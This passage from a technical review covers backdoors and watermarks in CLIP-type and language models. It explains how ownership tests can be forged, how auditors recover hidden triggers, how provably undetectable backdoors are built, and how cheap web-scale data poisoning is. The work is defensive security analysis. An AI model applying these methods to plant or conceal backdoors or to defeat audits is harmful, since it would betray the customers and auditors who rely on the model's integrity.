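| Amazon's Rekognition face service | 42.4 | 59.0 | 68.4 |

Both image classifiers differed from the claimant's model in architecture and training data. The Rekognition result is slightly less impressive because that test had only two labels, so each input had only one possible wrong answer. Even so, the test would have wrongly supported a claim that Amazon had copied a small academic model.

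The attack also takes little computing time. On CIFAR-10, preparing the images took less than 14 minutes, plus 18 minutes for each of the ten extra models. The claimant's own model needed only 75.0% accuracy to beat the middle thresholds against an innocent model with 86.3% accuracy. Specifying the wrong labels in advance makes the attack harder on CIFAR-10, where the match rate fell to 69.3%, but on ImageNet the rate rose to 87.6%.

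False ownership claims should be even easier to make against soft prompts, since prompts for the same version of CLIP share its frozen encoders. Yang and colleagues computed adversarial images on CLIP without any tuned prompt, changing each pixel by at most 8 levels, and found that most of them also fooled CLIP with two kinds of tuned prompt. This doesn't quite forge a BWAP proof, because the attack counted any wrong answer as a success, whereas BWAP's verifier expects the model to assign every triggered image to one target class. Liu and colleagues' results with fixed labels suggest that a determined claimant could meet this requirement too, but nobody has tested it on BWAP.

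### Fingerprints that accuse the innocent

Found triggers and other fingerprints avoid the harm of an implanted backdoor, but they can accuse an innocent prompt even when everyone is honest. Yang and colleagues drew two separate training sets from Caltech101 and tuned one prompt on each, using MaPLe for one and another method, PromptSRC, for the other. They then asked three fingerprinting methods whether one prompt was a copy of the other:

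- Dataset Inference, which compares how far pictures lie from a model's decision boundaries, returned p-values of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$.
- UAP, which compares universal adversarial patterns, gave a similarity score of 100%.
- ADV-TRA, which follows a path of adversarial images across several decision boundaries, had a detection rate of 100%.

All three therefore identified an independent prompt as stolen. The experiment is small, with two prompts and one dataset, but the result is expected because nearly everything these methods measure comes from the CLIP encoders that both prompts share. HuRef made the same kind of mistake with two products built on one language model. Similar training data can also cause such errors. Liu and colleagues report that it can lead Dataset Inference to give very high scores to independent CIFAR-10 classifiers.

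A dishonest claimant can make these errors more likely. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, studied fingerprints that compare two models' outputs on a set of test images. Their claimant registers images altered so that any good classifier labels them correctly with high confidence, rather than adversarial images. Independent models then give nearly the same outputs, which the test counts as a sign of copying.

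Shao and colleagues conclude that all three methods they attacked are vulnerable. With ModelDiff, the distance between independent dog-breed classifiers fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. The evidence for Zest is weaker because its distance fell from 0.177 to 0.114 but stayed above the 0.095 for real copies.

Shao and colleagues trace false ownership claims to the lack of a fixed target, since any pair of similar outputs counts as a match. They have the owner first choose a signature $F$, a string of $+1$s and $-1$s, and then adjust her test pictures until her model's outputs produce it. A suspect model must reproduce $F$ rather than merely resemble her model. They report that the test recognised every reused model, with no false alarms on independent models and no successful false claims.

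### Counterfeit triggers

A guilty defendant can also answer an accusation with its own trigger. In *Forging the Unforgeable*, Li and colleagues imagine a company rightly accused of training a classifier on a watermarked public dataset. The company searches the dataset for triggered pictures, which often have unusual high-frequency patterns. On CIFAR-10, this search was 90.2% accurate for BadNets' patches and over 99% accurate for five other watermarks. The company then runs the pictures it finds through its classifier to identify the target class, and trains a clean model on the remaining pictures for comparison.

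A small generator network then produces a new pattern that looks different from the owner's trigger. The network is trained so that the pattern gets the same response from the accused classifier as the owner's trigger does, while the clean model still classifies pictures carrying the pattern correctly. Across all watermarks, two datasets and two architectures, the counterfeits sent 86.9% to 100% of pictures to the target class, compared with 81.0% to 100% for the originals. The company can now run the owner's test with its own trigger and get an equally convincing p-value.

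Li and colleagues also prove that a verifier who looks only at the model's responses can't tell the two triggers apart. This is true almost by definition, because the proof assumes that both triggers get the same responses. The counterfeit works because the classifier learned the owner's backdoor, so if anything it confirms that the company used the dataset. It does cast doubt on who planted the backdoor, but a dated record of the owner's trigger would settle that.

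The experiments used ordinary image classifiers, but they also matter for backdoor watermarks. If several patterns activate the same backdoor, an owner whose trigger leaks can't protect her customers by switching to another trigger.

### Ownership in the order of extra classes

SWAP, the method in the study by Yang and colleagues, marks ownership with the order of class scores instead of wrong answers. CLIP can score a picture against any class name, including names unrelated to the task. The owner picks a few unrelated names ("Target 1" to "Target 4" in the experiments) and tunes the prompt so that their scores always come out in a specific order. The top-scoring class overall, which is the one the customer sees, should stay the same.

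Let $z_i(x)$ be the score of the $i$th extra class for picture $x$, which is the cosine similarity divided by CLIP's temperature. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_f+\lambda\,\mathcal L_o,\qquad \mathcal L_o=\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\max\big(0,\;\varepsilon-(z_{i+1}(x)-z_i(x))\big).$$

Here $\mathcal L_f$ is the usual classification loss on the real classes, $n$ is the number of extra classes, and $\lambda$ is set to 1. The order loss $\mathcal L_o$ is zero once each extra class scores at least $\varepsilon=0.5$ higher than the one before it. At a temperature of 0.01, that is a difference of only 0.005 in cosine similarity, so all four classes fit into a range of 0.015, half the gap between dog and cat in the opening example.

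To test a suspect, the verifier sends 100 ordinary pictures together with the four extra names and ranks the four scores for each picture. She then adds up how many places each class is from where it should be. The total is 0 for the correct order, 2 if two neighbours have swapped places, and 8 if the order is reversed. Random orders average 5. The suspect passes the ownership test, and so counts as a copy, if a t-test finds that its average is below 0.5 at the 1% significance level. A copy is still caught if two neighbours have swapped places on 16 of the 100 pictures. (Yang and colleagues also derive an average below which the test always detects a copy. Their formula gives about 0.015 for these settings, but its last step drops a factor of 8, and the correct value is about 0.20.)

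Like GuardVLA's watermark for robots, SWAP has no trigger picture that could make the model fail. Someone who learns the four names SWAP uses can only use them to get four scores that no customer needs. In tests with three tuning methods on ImageNet, Caltech101 and a dataset of cats and dogs, these scores were in the right order for between 99.36% and 99.99% of pictures, and the harm scores were 0.00 or 0.01. Across eleven datasets, harm scores ranged from −0.08 to 0.04.

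The verifier needs more access for this test than for BWAP. The service has to accept new class names and return their scores, even when the scores are tiny. A thief can block the test completely by offering a fixed list of classes or returning only the winning label.

### Attacks on the order

Yang and colleagues also tried to make false ownership claims against SWAP. They computed adversarial images on plain CLIP, and innocent prompts gave the claimed order on 4% to 16% of those images. This is weak evidence about the risk of false claims, because the attack worked on at most 13% of images even on the model they were made for.

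A stronger version of the test used two tuned prompts to prepare the images and a third as the innocent victim. The claimed order appeared on 89% to 98% of images with the first two prompts, but on only 5% to 7% with the third, close to the 4.2% expected from random orders. This is good evidence that the order is harder to forge than a wrong label. However, Liu and colleagues found that two extra models weren't enough for their attack on CIFAR-10, and used ten. Ten prompts would be easy to tune, so it would be worth repeating the test with that many.

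A thief can also try to overwrite the watermark by tuning the stolen prompt on her own order, such as "Miqi 1" to "Miqi 4". After five rounds of training, the owner's order still appeared on at least 99.23% of pictures, but the thief's appeared on 97% to 99%. The prompt then supports two ownership claims, and the test can't show which came first.

If the thief knows the owner's class names, she can try to erase the order. Yang and colleagues simulated this by reversing the sign of the order loss $\mathcal L_o$, and the watermark survived on at least 99.94% of pictures. But this was a weak attack, because once the scores are far enough apart, $\mathcal L_o$ is zero and stays zero under small changes to the prompt, so reversing its sign produces almost no gradient. A thief would do better to train the same four names into a different order, and the ease of adding the "Miqi" order suggests that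 this might work. She could learn the names from the verifier's queries, so an owner should keep a second set of names in reserve.

### Are 100 pictures 100 pieces of evidence?

Four classes can appear in $4!=24$ orders. If an innocent model chose a new order at random for every picture, the chance of matching the owner's order on all 100 would be $(1/24)^{100}$, or about $10^{-138}$. But if it gives the same order for every picture, the chance is 1 in 24, however many pictures the verifier sends. The t-test can't distinguish these two cases, because getting the right order on all 100 pictures leaves no variation and gives a p-value of 0 in both.

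CLIP has a property that makes a favourite order plausible. According to *Mind the Gap* (2022), its features lie in a narrow cone, with an average cosine similarity well above zero. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) likewise describes the image features as a cloud whose centre is away from the origin. One can therefore split the features of any picture into the average $\mu$ of all pictures and a remainder $r(x)$. If all features have length one, the similarity to extra class $t_i$ is

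$$f(x)\cdot g(t_i)=\mu\cdot g(t_i)+r(x)\cdot g(t_i).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the image. If it varies more between the extra classes than the second term does, the order of those classes will be the same for every image. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) contains a related calculation, in which shifting all image features by a fixed amount gives each class a bias that is the same for every image.

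The results for innocent prompts suggest that different pictures provide only partly independent evidence. Yang and colleagues note that the owner's order appears about 4% of the time on average and conclude that the order is completely random. But individual rates range from 0.12% to 10.63%, and both extremes occur on the same collection of textures with the same tuning method. A rate of 0.12% implies at least 800 pictures, and with that many, independent random orders would almost always give a rate between 2% and 7%. The pictures are therefore not fully independent, although no innocent prompt came close to matching on all of them.

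None of the 36 independently tuned prompts in the study passed the ownership test either. That is reassuring, but if the actual rate of false claims were 8%, 36 prompts would still produce no false claims about one time in twenty, so the experiments can't rule out a rate of 1 in 24 (about 4%).

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, explain the general mistake of estimating a false-positive rate by testing many samples on one model. Such tests measure how that model's behavior varies between samples, but the false-positive rate depends on how other innocent models would have behaved. In their example, a model happens to behave oddly on the disputed item, which no number of tests on other items would reveal.

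They also offer a solution that suits SWAP well. If the owner draws her secret at random from a set of possibilities, independently of the suspect model, the false-positive rate is at most the share of possibilities that would pass. For SWAP, at most one order can pass on any given model, because two different orders are at least 2 apart and the average distance must be below 0.5. The rate is therefore at most 1 in 24 with four classes, even if all 100 pictures give the same order, and at most 1 in $8!=40{,}320$ with eight classes.

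A 1-in-24 chance of accusing the wrong company is far too high for a court. Extra pictures help average out noise, but lowering that chance requires more classes. Yang and colleagues found that SWAP kept working as they added classes, so eight classes seem feasible.

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee depends on a random draw, but "Target 1" to "Target 4" in ascending order is far from random. A dishonest claimant could also look for four ordinary words that plain CLIP ranks in the same order for almost every picture. Many innocent prompts would probably keep that order, and she could claim them all. The false-claim experiments changed only the pictures, not the class names, so they don't cover this attack. If a judge or a public lottery drew the order after the claimant had named her words, the attack would succeed only 1 time in 24 with four words, or 1 in 40,320 with eight.

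### What timestamped registration settles

Registration dates can settle many of these disputes. In the procedure that Shao and colleagues describe, a developer registers her model and its ownership evidence with a trusted third party, which records the time. If two people claim the same model, the later registration loses. This rule works against a thief who adds a "Miqi" order to a stolen prompt, a company that produces a counterfeit trigger after an accusation, and a claimant who computes adversarial images on a model that its developer has already registered.

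Registration doesn't stop a claimant who prepares in advance. The adversarial images of Liu and colleagues carry a genuine early timestamp, and they work on models trained later. A timestamp also doesn't show how the trigger set was made. A claimant could tune 24 prompts, each with a different order of the same four classes, register them all, and later present whichever one matches. Tuning soft prompts takes little enough compute to make this practical, so a registry would have to limit the number of entries or require more classes.

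Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge generate the trigger set herself, or test the claimant's set on independent models and reject it if those models also count as stolen. The second check would catch most transferable images. It takes a lot of compute for large models, but a judge could easily tune a few dozen independent soft prompts. She would have to keep them private and limit the number of claims, because a claimant who can query them could design images that pass her check but still make other independent models count as stolen.

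Registration also helps only those who use it. Liu and colleagues knew of no model with such a timestamp when they wrote. A small developer who never registered her model could face a claimant with an earlier date and have only release notes and training logs as evidence. If a thief registers a stolen model before its owner does, the dates support the thief's claim.

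## How can an auditor find a hidden trigger in a delivered model?

A customer who pays a provider to tune CLIP can give the finished model to an auditor before using it. The auditor doesn't know whether the model has a trigger or what it looks like, but she has the weights and can search for one using a method called trigger inversion. For each class, she looks for a pattern that makes the model assign every picture to that class, and records how easily the search succeeds. The search should be similarly hard for all classes in a clean model, but much easier for the attacker's target class in a backdoored one.

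### The smallest patch that works

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, developed the classic version for ordinary image classifiers. For each class $t$, the auditor optimises a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern covers the picture $x$:

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta,\qquad \min_{m,\Delta}\;\mathbb E_x\big[\ell(t,f(x'))\big]+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

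The first term is small when the classifier $f$ assigns the altered pictures to class $t$, and the second is the sum of the mask's values. The auditor adjusts the weight $\lambda$ so that the pattern makes $f$ assign more than 99% of her clean pictures to class $t$ while covering as little of them as possible.

If an attacker has trained a 16-pixel trigger into the model, changing 16 pixels is enough to reach her target class from any picture. Reaching another class normally takes many more, so the auditor looks for a class with an unusually small mask, which is the set of pixels that must change to reach that class. She measures how far each mask size is from the median, then divides by 1.4826 times the median of those distances to get a score. She flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its score exceeds 2. For example, if ten classes have mask sizes of 12 and 70 to 110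 in steps of 5, the median size is 87.5 and the median distance is 12.5. The class with mask size 12 scores $75.5/(1.4826\times12.5)\approx4.1$ and is flagged, while the class with mask size 70 scores only 0.9.

All six backdoored models in the experiments scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. For handwritten digits, the recovered patch was in the right place and had a size of 12, compared with 16 for the real trigger. For one face recogniser, the recovered patch was less than a tenth as large as the real trigger and in a different place. Trigger inversion therefore finds a pattern that activates the backdoor, but not necessarily the attacker's pattern.

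The method depends on the trigger being small. On traffic signs, it could no longer distinguish white squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, from the changes that untargeted classes required. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, add that methods of this type miss triggers without a fixed pattern, such as a change in the picture's style.

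BadCLIP's trigger is a fixed, faint pattern that covers the whole picture. To imitate its change of up to 4 of 255 brightness levels, the mask needs a value of at least 4/255 at every pixel. Over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, these values add up to about 787, about the same as for a solid patch of 28 by 28 pixels. The size penalty therefore does not favor the faint pattern over a strong patch, and a large enough patch can push CLIP towards any class, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

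Jindal and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on prompt-tuned CLIP models for Caltech101. The target class had a mask size of 3,836 in the BadCLIP model and 9,875 in a clean model, where another class had a mask size of about 17,350. Because mask sizes differ so much between classes in a clean model, a somewhat smaller mask is weak evidence of a backdoor.

Detectors that examine CLIP's encoders can't help here either, because BadCLIP leaves the encoders unchanged.

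### How CLIP-Inspector searches

CLIP-Inspector, which Jindal and colleagues published in April 2026, limits the strength of the pattern instead of its area. Every pixel may change, but by no more than 4 brightness levels. For each candidate class $c$, the auditor looks for the pattern $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 4/255}\;\frac1{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[s_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\neq c}s_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big].$$

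Here $s_k(x)$ is the similarity between picture $x$ and class $k$, with the prompt recomputed for each altered picture. The expression in brackets is the margin, which is the similarity for class $c$ minus the highest similarity for any other class.

The margin is a better objective than the target's similarity alone. A pattern that moves the text features of all classes can raise both the target's similarity and a competitor's without changing the predicted class. On four datasets with BadCLIP models, patterns that maximised the margin made the models classify 91% of pictures as the real target, against 78% for patterns that maximised only the target's similarity. Patterns optimised with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, reached 81%.

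The set $D$ contains 1,000 unlabelled photographs from a public collection, none of which shows a candidate class. Unrelated pictures work because BadCLIP's trigger is effective on almost any picture, and using them means the customer doesn't have to share her own data. Pictures from the customer's task would have raised the recovered patterns' success rate on BadCLIP models only from 95% to 99%. The number of pictures matters more, since success fell to 89% with 500 and to 60% with 100.

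The search goes through the 1,000 pictures once, in 32 steps, and never changes the model. Scanning 50 classes takes less than an hour on one A100 graphics card. Jindal and colleagues tested at most 50 classes per dataset and made sure the attacker's target was among them. A real auditor wouldn't know which classes to leave out. At the same speed, scanning all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take up to 20 hours, which is still feasible.

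### From search results to a verdict

For each class, the auditor records the recovered pattern's attack success rate on pictures that the search didn't use, and the average loss during the search. The loss is the negative of the margin, so a low loss means an easy search. In the Caltech101 model with BadCLIP, the target class's pattern worked on 95% of pictures, and no other class's pattern worked on more than 29%.

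CLIP-Inspector converts both numbers into standard scores, which give the distance from the average over all classes in standard deviations, and subtracts one from the other:

$$S(c)=z_{\text{ASR}}(c)-z_{\text{loss}}(c).$$

It then standardises the values of $S$ in the same way and flags the model if the highest standardised value is at least 2. The class with that value is the suspected target.

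A threshold of 2 looks too low for this many classes. If 50 innocent classes had independent scores with a normal distribution, at least one would reach 2 in about two thirds of clean models:

$$1-0.977^{50}\approx 0.68 .$$

A rule that appears only in the paper's supplement probably prevents most of these false alarms. The rule is to ignore a score if the recovered pattern works on fewer than half of the pictures. In the clean Caltech101 model, no class's pattern worked on more than 34% of them. Anyone using the method should therefore apply both rules.

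### The test on 50 models

For each of ten datasets, Jindal and colleagues prepared one clean model and four backdoored ones, using the BadCLIP, Blended, WaNet and SIBA attacks. CLIP-Inspector correctly classified 38 of the 40 backdoored models and nine of the ten clean ones, or 47 of 50 overall.

They also adapted Neural Cleanse and Pixel Backdoor, a later method that counts changed pixels, to prompt-tuned CLIP. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would give 0.5. CLIP-Inspector's 0.973 means that the backdoored model scored higher in about 389 of the 400 possible pairs.

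| | CLIP-Inspector | Neural Cleanse | Pixel Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.973 | 0.495 | 0.687 |
| Target classes found, out of 40 | 37 | 4 | 24 |
| Innocent classes flagged, out of 2,180 | 3 | 140 | 55 |
| Time for 50 classes | under 1 hour | 6 hours | 8 hours |

CLIP-Inspector made three errors. It flagged the clean model for aircraft types as backdoored, and it missed the WaNet backdoor in the texture model and the BadCLIP backdoor in the satellite-image model. The counts per class imply that it also flagged the wrong class in the satellite-image model with the WaNet backdoor, though its verdict on that model still counts as correct.

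Jindal and colleagues blame the datasets, whose classes are hard to tell apart. Even the clean models recognised only 32% to 50% of pictures from classes not in their training data. They argue that nobody would bother to backdoor such a weak model. That may be true for aircraft, but the clean satellite model was 91% accurate on the classes it was tuned for, so a customer might well use it.

The formula may also help explain the trouble with satellite pictures. That dataset has only ten classes, and no standard score among ten values can exceed 3. If two classes stand out equally, neither can score above 2. A threshold that depends on the number of classes would be an easy improvement.

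An attacker who knew how CLIP-Inspector works and trained the backdoor to evade it still failed in most cases, and the attack became much less reliable. CLIP-Inspector also flagged three models with the backdoor in the image encoder instead of the prompt, although that is a small sample.

### Using the recovered trigger for repair

The recovered pattern can also help remove the backdoor. The auditor stamps it on a small set of clean pictures, keeps their correct labels and briefly continues tuning the model on them, which teaches it to ignore the pattern. Unlike the search, this requires labelled pictures from the customer's task.

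Averaged over ten datasets and five kinds of attack, the attack success rate fell from 84.37% to 6.10%, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed at about 81%. Jindal and colleagues also ran the controls that such a result needs:

| Pictures used for further tuning | Attack success afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 64.6 |
| Pictures with random noise | 52.7 |
| Pictures with a pattern recovered for the wrong class | 47.0 |
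| Pictures with the pattern recovered for the suspected target | 6.1 |

WaNet's trigger slightly warps the picture, while the recovered pattern is faint noise added to the pixels. Training against the noise still reduced WaNet's success rate from 93% to 5%, whereas training on clean pictures alone left it at 83%. The two triggers must therefore act on the model in much the same way, despite looking different.

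The repair is likely to leave much of the backdoor in place if the auditor trains against a pattern for the wrong class, as she would have done with the satellite model above.

### How much an alarm means

In the test, 80% of the models had a backdoor. Among real deliveries the share is surely much lower, and this changes what an alarm means. Take a detector that flags 95% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones, which are CLIP-Inspector's rates in the test. Suppose that one model in 100 has a backdoor. Of 10,000 delivered models, 100 are backdoored and 95 of these set off the alarm. So do 990 of the 9,900 clean ones. The probability that a flagged model is backdoored is then

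$$\frac{0.95\times0.01}{0.95\times0.01+0.10\times0.99}=\frac{95}{1085}\approx 9\% .$$

About ten in eleven alarms would concern an honest provider. If the customer had good reason to suspect a backdoor and put the chance of one at 25% before the audit, an alarm would raise it to 76%. A pass is more informative when backdoors are rare, because only 5 of the 8,915 models that pass have one.

The 10% false-alarm rate is the least certain number in this calculation, because it comes from a single false alarm among ten clean models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%. At the lower end, 79% of flagged models in the example would be backdoored, but at the upper end only 2% would be, so the test can't show whether an alarm is strong evidence or almost none.

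Auditors could settle this by testing more clean models, since soft prompts take little compute to tune. If 300 clean models from varied tasks produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate would very likely be below 1%, and about half of the flagged models in the example would be backdoored.

Until then, repairing a flagged model makes more sense than accusing its provider. A needless repair seems to do little harm. When *Neural Cleanse* flagged classes that had no backdoor in two face recognisers, patching them reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

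### When the auditor doesn't know the possible targets

CLIP-Inspector needs a list of classes, which a customer has after choosing a task. Someone who downloads a pretrained CLIP model from a public repository may not have chosen a task yet, and the attacker's target could then be any word or phrase.

Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *SEER*, search for the image trigger and the target text together. Trying each of the 49,152 entries in CLIP's vocabulary with Neural Cleanse would take about 20 days by their estimate. SEER instead treats the target's text features $F$ as one more thing to optimise:

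$$\min_{m,\Delta,F}\;1-\mathbb E_x\big[\cos(f(x'),F)\big]+\lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert F-F_0\rVert_2 .$$

The altered picture $x'$ has the same form as in Neural Cleanse, and $f$ is now the image encoder. The search starts from $F_0$, the average of the text features of all vocabulary entries, and the last term keeps $F$ near $F_0$. In a backdoored model, the trigger moves every picture towards the same text, so the pattern and the text features soon converge. In one model with the target "airplane", the word "airplanes" rose from rank 34,662 to first after a single round.

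The score is $-\ln(1-S)$, where $S$ is the average cosine similarity at the end of the search. A model counts as backdoored if its score is above 3, which corresponds to a similarity of more than 0.95. Zhu and colleagues tested SEER on 50 backdoored and 50 clean CLIP models of several sizes. It detected 46 of the backdoored models, found the right target text for 45 of them, and flagged none of the clean models. It took less than ten minutes per model.

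These figures are a little optimistic, because Zhu and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing that it separated most of the same models. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, finding no false alarms in 50 clean models would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. Testing 50 clean models still gives better evidence than testing ten.

SEER and CLIP-Inspector cover different deliveries. SEER examines only the two encoders, so it has nothing to find in a BadCLIP model.

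### Triggers in the text

An attacker can put the trigger in the caption instead of the picture. A backdoored text encoder might treat any sentence containing "zzzz" as if it were "cat". In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built AMDET to detect this kind of backdoor.

A trigger word makes the tokens of a sentence look alike inside the encoder. The encoder represents each token as a list of numbers, and the average cosine similarity between these lists was typically around 0.8 in triggered sentences, clearly higher than in ordinary ones. The cause seems to be the attention weights, which normally concentrate on the marker at the start of the sentence. In a triggered sentence they concentrate on the trigger word, and its meaning replaces that of the other words.

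Words are harder to search than pixels because they can't be changed gradually. AMDET avoids this problem by optimising a vector, similar to those in a soft prompt, that it inserts at the start of 4,000 sample texts. The vector should make the tokens of each text alike and move the text's features away from their original position. It should also have a different effect on an "anchor", an earlier version of the model that the auditor trusts.

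This search sometimes succeeds on clean models too. Wang and colleagues found such a vector for OpenAI's official CLIP, although nobody had planted it. The vector makes the encoder ignore the rest of the sentence. Wang and colleagues call it a natural backdoor and compare it to universal adversarial patterns, which Gao and colleagues call "ghost" backdoors. An auditor who finds a working trigger therefore still has to show that somebody trained it into the model.

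AMDET does this by examining how the loss changes when the vector moves slightly. The loss forms a smooth bowl around planted triggers but is irregular around natural ones. AMDET calculates the curvature at many nearby points and raises an alarm only if at least 80% of the values are positive. When this threshold was lowered to 60%, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 76% to 63% in one set of experiments.

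AMDET's main test covered 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean text encoders from three model families. On average, 92% of its alarms were correct and it found 89% of the backdoors. The average F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 89.90%. A scan took five to six minutes. For CLIP, about 87% of the alarms were correct. If the test used equal numbers of clean and backdoored CLIP encoders, as the totals suggest, roughly 13% of the clean ones set off an alarm. At that rate, if one encoder in 100 were backdoored, only about 6% of flagged encoders would be backdoored. This estimate is much more reliable than the one for CLIP-Inspector because it is based on hundreds of clean models.

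The three detectors need different things from the customer:

| Detector | Part of the model | Trigger | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Inspector | Whole tuned classifier | In the picture | All weights, a list of possible target classes, 1,000 unlabelled pictures |
| SEER | Pretrained image and text encoders | In the picture | Weights of both encoders, a vocabulary, 5,000 unlabelled pictures |
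| AMDET | Text encoder | In the text | Encoder weights, a trusted earlier model, 4,000 texts |

None of them requires the training data or an example of the trigger. All three need the weights, so a customer who only rents access to a model can't use them without the provider's help.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Trigger inversion works when a backdoor makes one class unusually easy to reach. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some models, an attacker with complete control over the training can avoid leaving any such clue, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers assume.

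They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. If $h$ is an honest model and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, every efficient test $A$ must satisfy

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|\approx 0 .$$

An efficient detector would then flag clean and backdoored models equally often, so its AUROC would be about 0.5 whatever search method it used. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size. A slower test might succeed, but it could take too long for an auditor to use.

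One of their constructions works for any model but hides the backdoor only from auditors who can't inspect the weights. It adds a digital signature check to the model, as the circuit of Ngo and colleagues does. Without the secret key, nobody can find an input on which the altered model and the original give different outputs. An auditor who reads the weights might still notice the added check.

The stronger construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, an older method that passes the input through randomly drawn wave functions and trains only the layer on top. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers. She draws them so that they contain a secret pattern, which later lets her change the classification of any input by altering it slightly.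 To tell these numbers from truly random ones, the auditor would have to solve a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar result holds for a simple neural network with one layer of random units.

These proofs don't carry over directly to a tuned CLIP prompt. They rely on random numbers that stay unchanged in the finished model, whereas prompt tuning adjusts the small network that computes the prompt. The 50-model test shows that BadCLIP is clearly detectable, and Goldwasser and colleagues themselves expect backdoors from poisoned data to usually leave detectable traces. But nobody has proved that a provider couldn't hide a less detectable backdoor in a prompt, so an audit can only rule out the kinds of backdoor that its search can find.

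Customers can also try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise to every input, which can mask a weak trigger. The customer has to know roughly how strong the trigger may be, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a stronger one. Further training is less reliable, because Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based backdoor can survive it.

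They also discuss proofs that the provider ran the agreed training correctly, with random numbers she didn't choose. A simpler check may work for soft prompts. If the customer sets the random seed and receives the training code, an auditor can repeat the tuning on the same few pictures and compare the results. This only works if the customer can specify the training in advance, and many customers hire a provider because they can't do that.

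Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, replies that one common type of backdoor can't have this kind of protection. In this type, the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger enters the training only through the labels of poisoned examples, so the training procedure has to learn the rule from them. Anyone with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way.

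Experiments on four language models were consistent with the argument. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the text, the attack and the reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed no better than guessing.

The result is consistent with that of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker tampers with the random numbers instead of the labels. It doesn't cover a provider who writes a backdoor directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024, so a customer who outsources the whole tuning process can't rely on it. Kaneko's defender also needs examples of triggered inputs. These usually come from deliberate attack exercises or the investigation of a real attack, and a customer who has just received her model has neither to draw on.

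## How can triggered images be caught in training data or in use?

CLIP-Inspector and the other detectors described so far examine a finished model, but a defender can also examine individual images. Developers can remove triggered images from the training data so that the model never learns the backdoor. Service operators can reject triggered images as they arrive, which makes a backdoor useless to the attacker even if it stays in the model.

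### Isolated pictures in the training data

CLIP-type models learn from captioned pictures collected from the web, and an attacker needs to control very few of these pictures to plant a backdoor. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, made an attack work on every test picture by adding a small patch to 0.01% of the training pictures. Such collections are usually lists of links, so an attacker can buy expired web addresses on the list and put their own pictures there. According to earlier work they cite, controlling 0.01% of a web-scale collection this way would cost about $10.

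Their filter first trains a CLIP model on the untrusted data, including the triggered images. The model places images with the same trigger close together and far from all others. The filter then takes random batches of 2,048 pairs. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch rarely contains more than one triggered image, so that image's nearest neighbours in the batch are clean and unusually far away.

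Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from picture $q$ to its $k$th nearest neighbour, with $k=16$. The most elaborate of the scores they tested, called DAO, compares this distance with the same distance for each neighbour $o$:

$$\text{DAO}_k(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{D_o}.$$

Here $N_k(q)$ is the set of neighbours, and $D_o$ estimates how many dimensions the data fill around $o$. A score well above 1 means the picture is more isolated than its neighbours. The exponent made almost no difference, and even the plain distance $d_k(q)$ worked nearly as well.

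The main tests used CC3M, a public collection with 2.3 million pairs still available. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 image encoder. The false-alarm column gives the share of clean pictures flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the triggered ones. The last two columns give the attack success rate before and after removing the highest-scoring 10% of pairs and retraining from scratch.

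| Attack | Poisoned (%) | AUROC | False alarms (%) | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01 | 0.9986 | 0.28 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 0.07 | 0.9706 | 11.45 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| Photo filter | 0.1 | 0.9962 | 0.27 | 78.7 | 9.6 |
| WaNet's warping | 0.1 | 0.9985 | 0.32 | 83.8 | 0.5 |
| Blended | 0.1 | 0.9988 | 0.03 | 75.9 | 0.6 |
| Stripes | 0.1 | 0.9969 | 0.05 | 67.3 | 0.2 |
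| Three triggers, one target | 0.1 | 0.9967 | 0.20 | 79.5 | 0.6 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1 | 0.9876 | 4.30 | 74.7 | 15.0 |

In the second row, the attacker adds the patch only to pictures whose captions already mention the target. These pairs are harder to find because their captions are correct.

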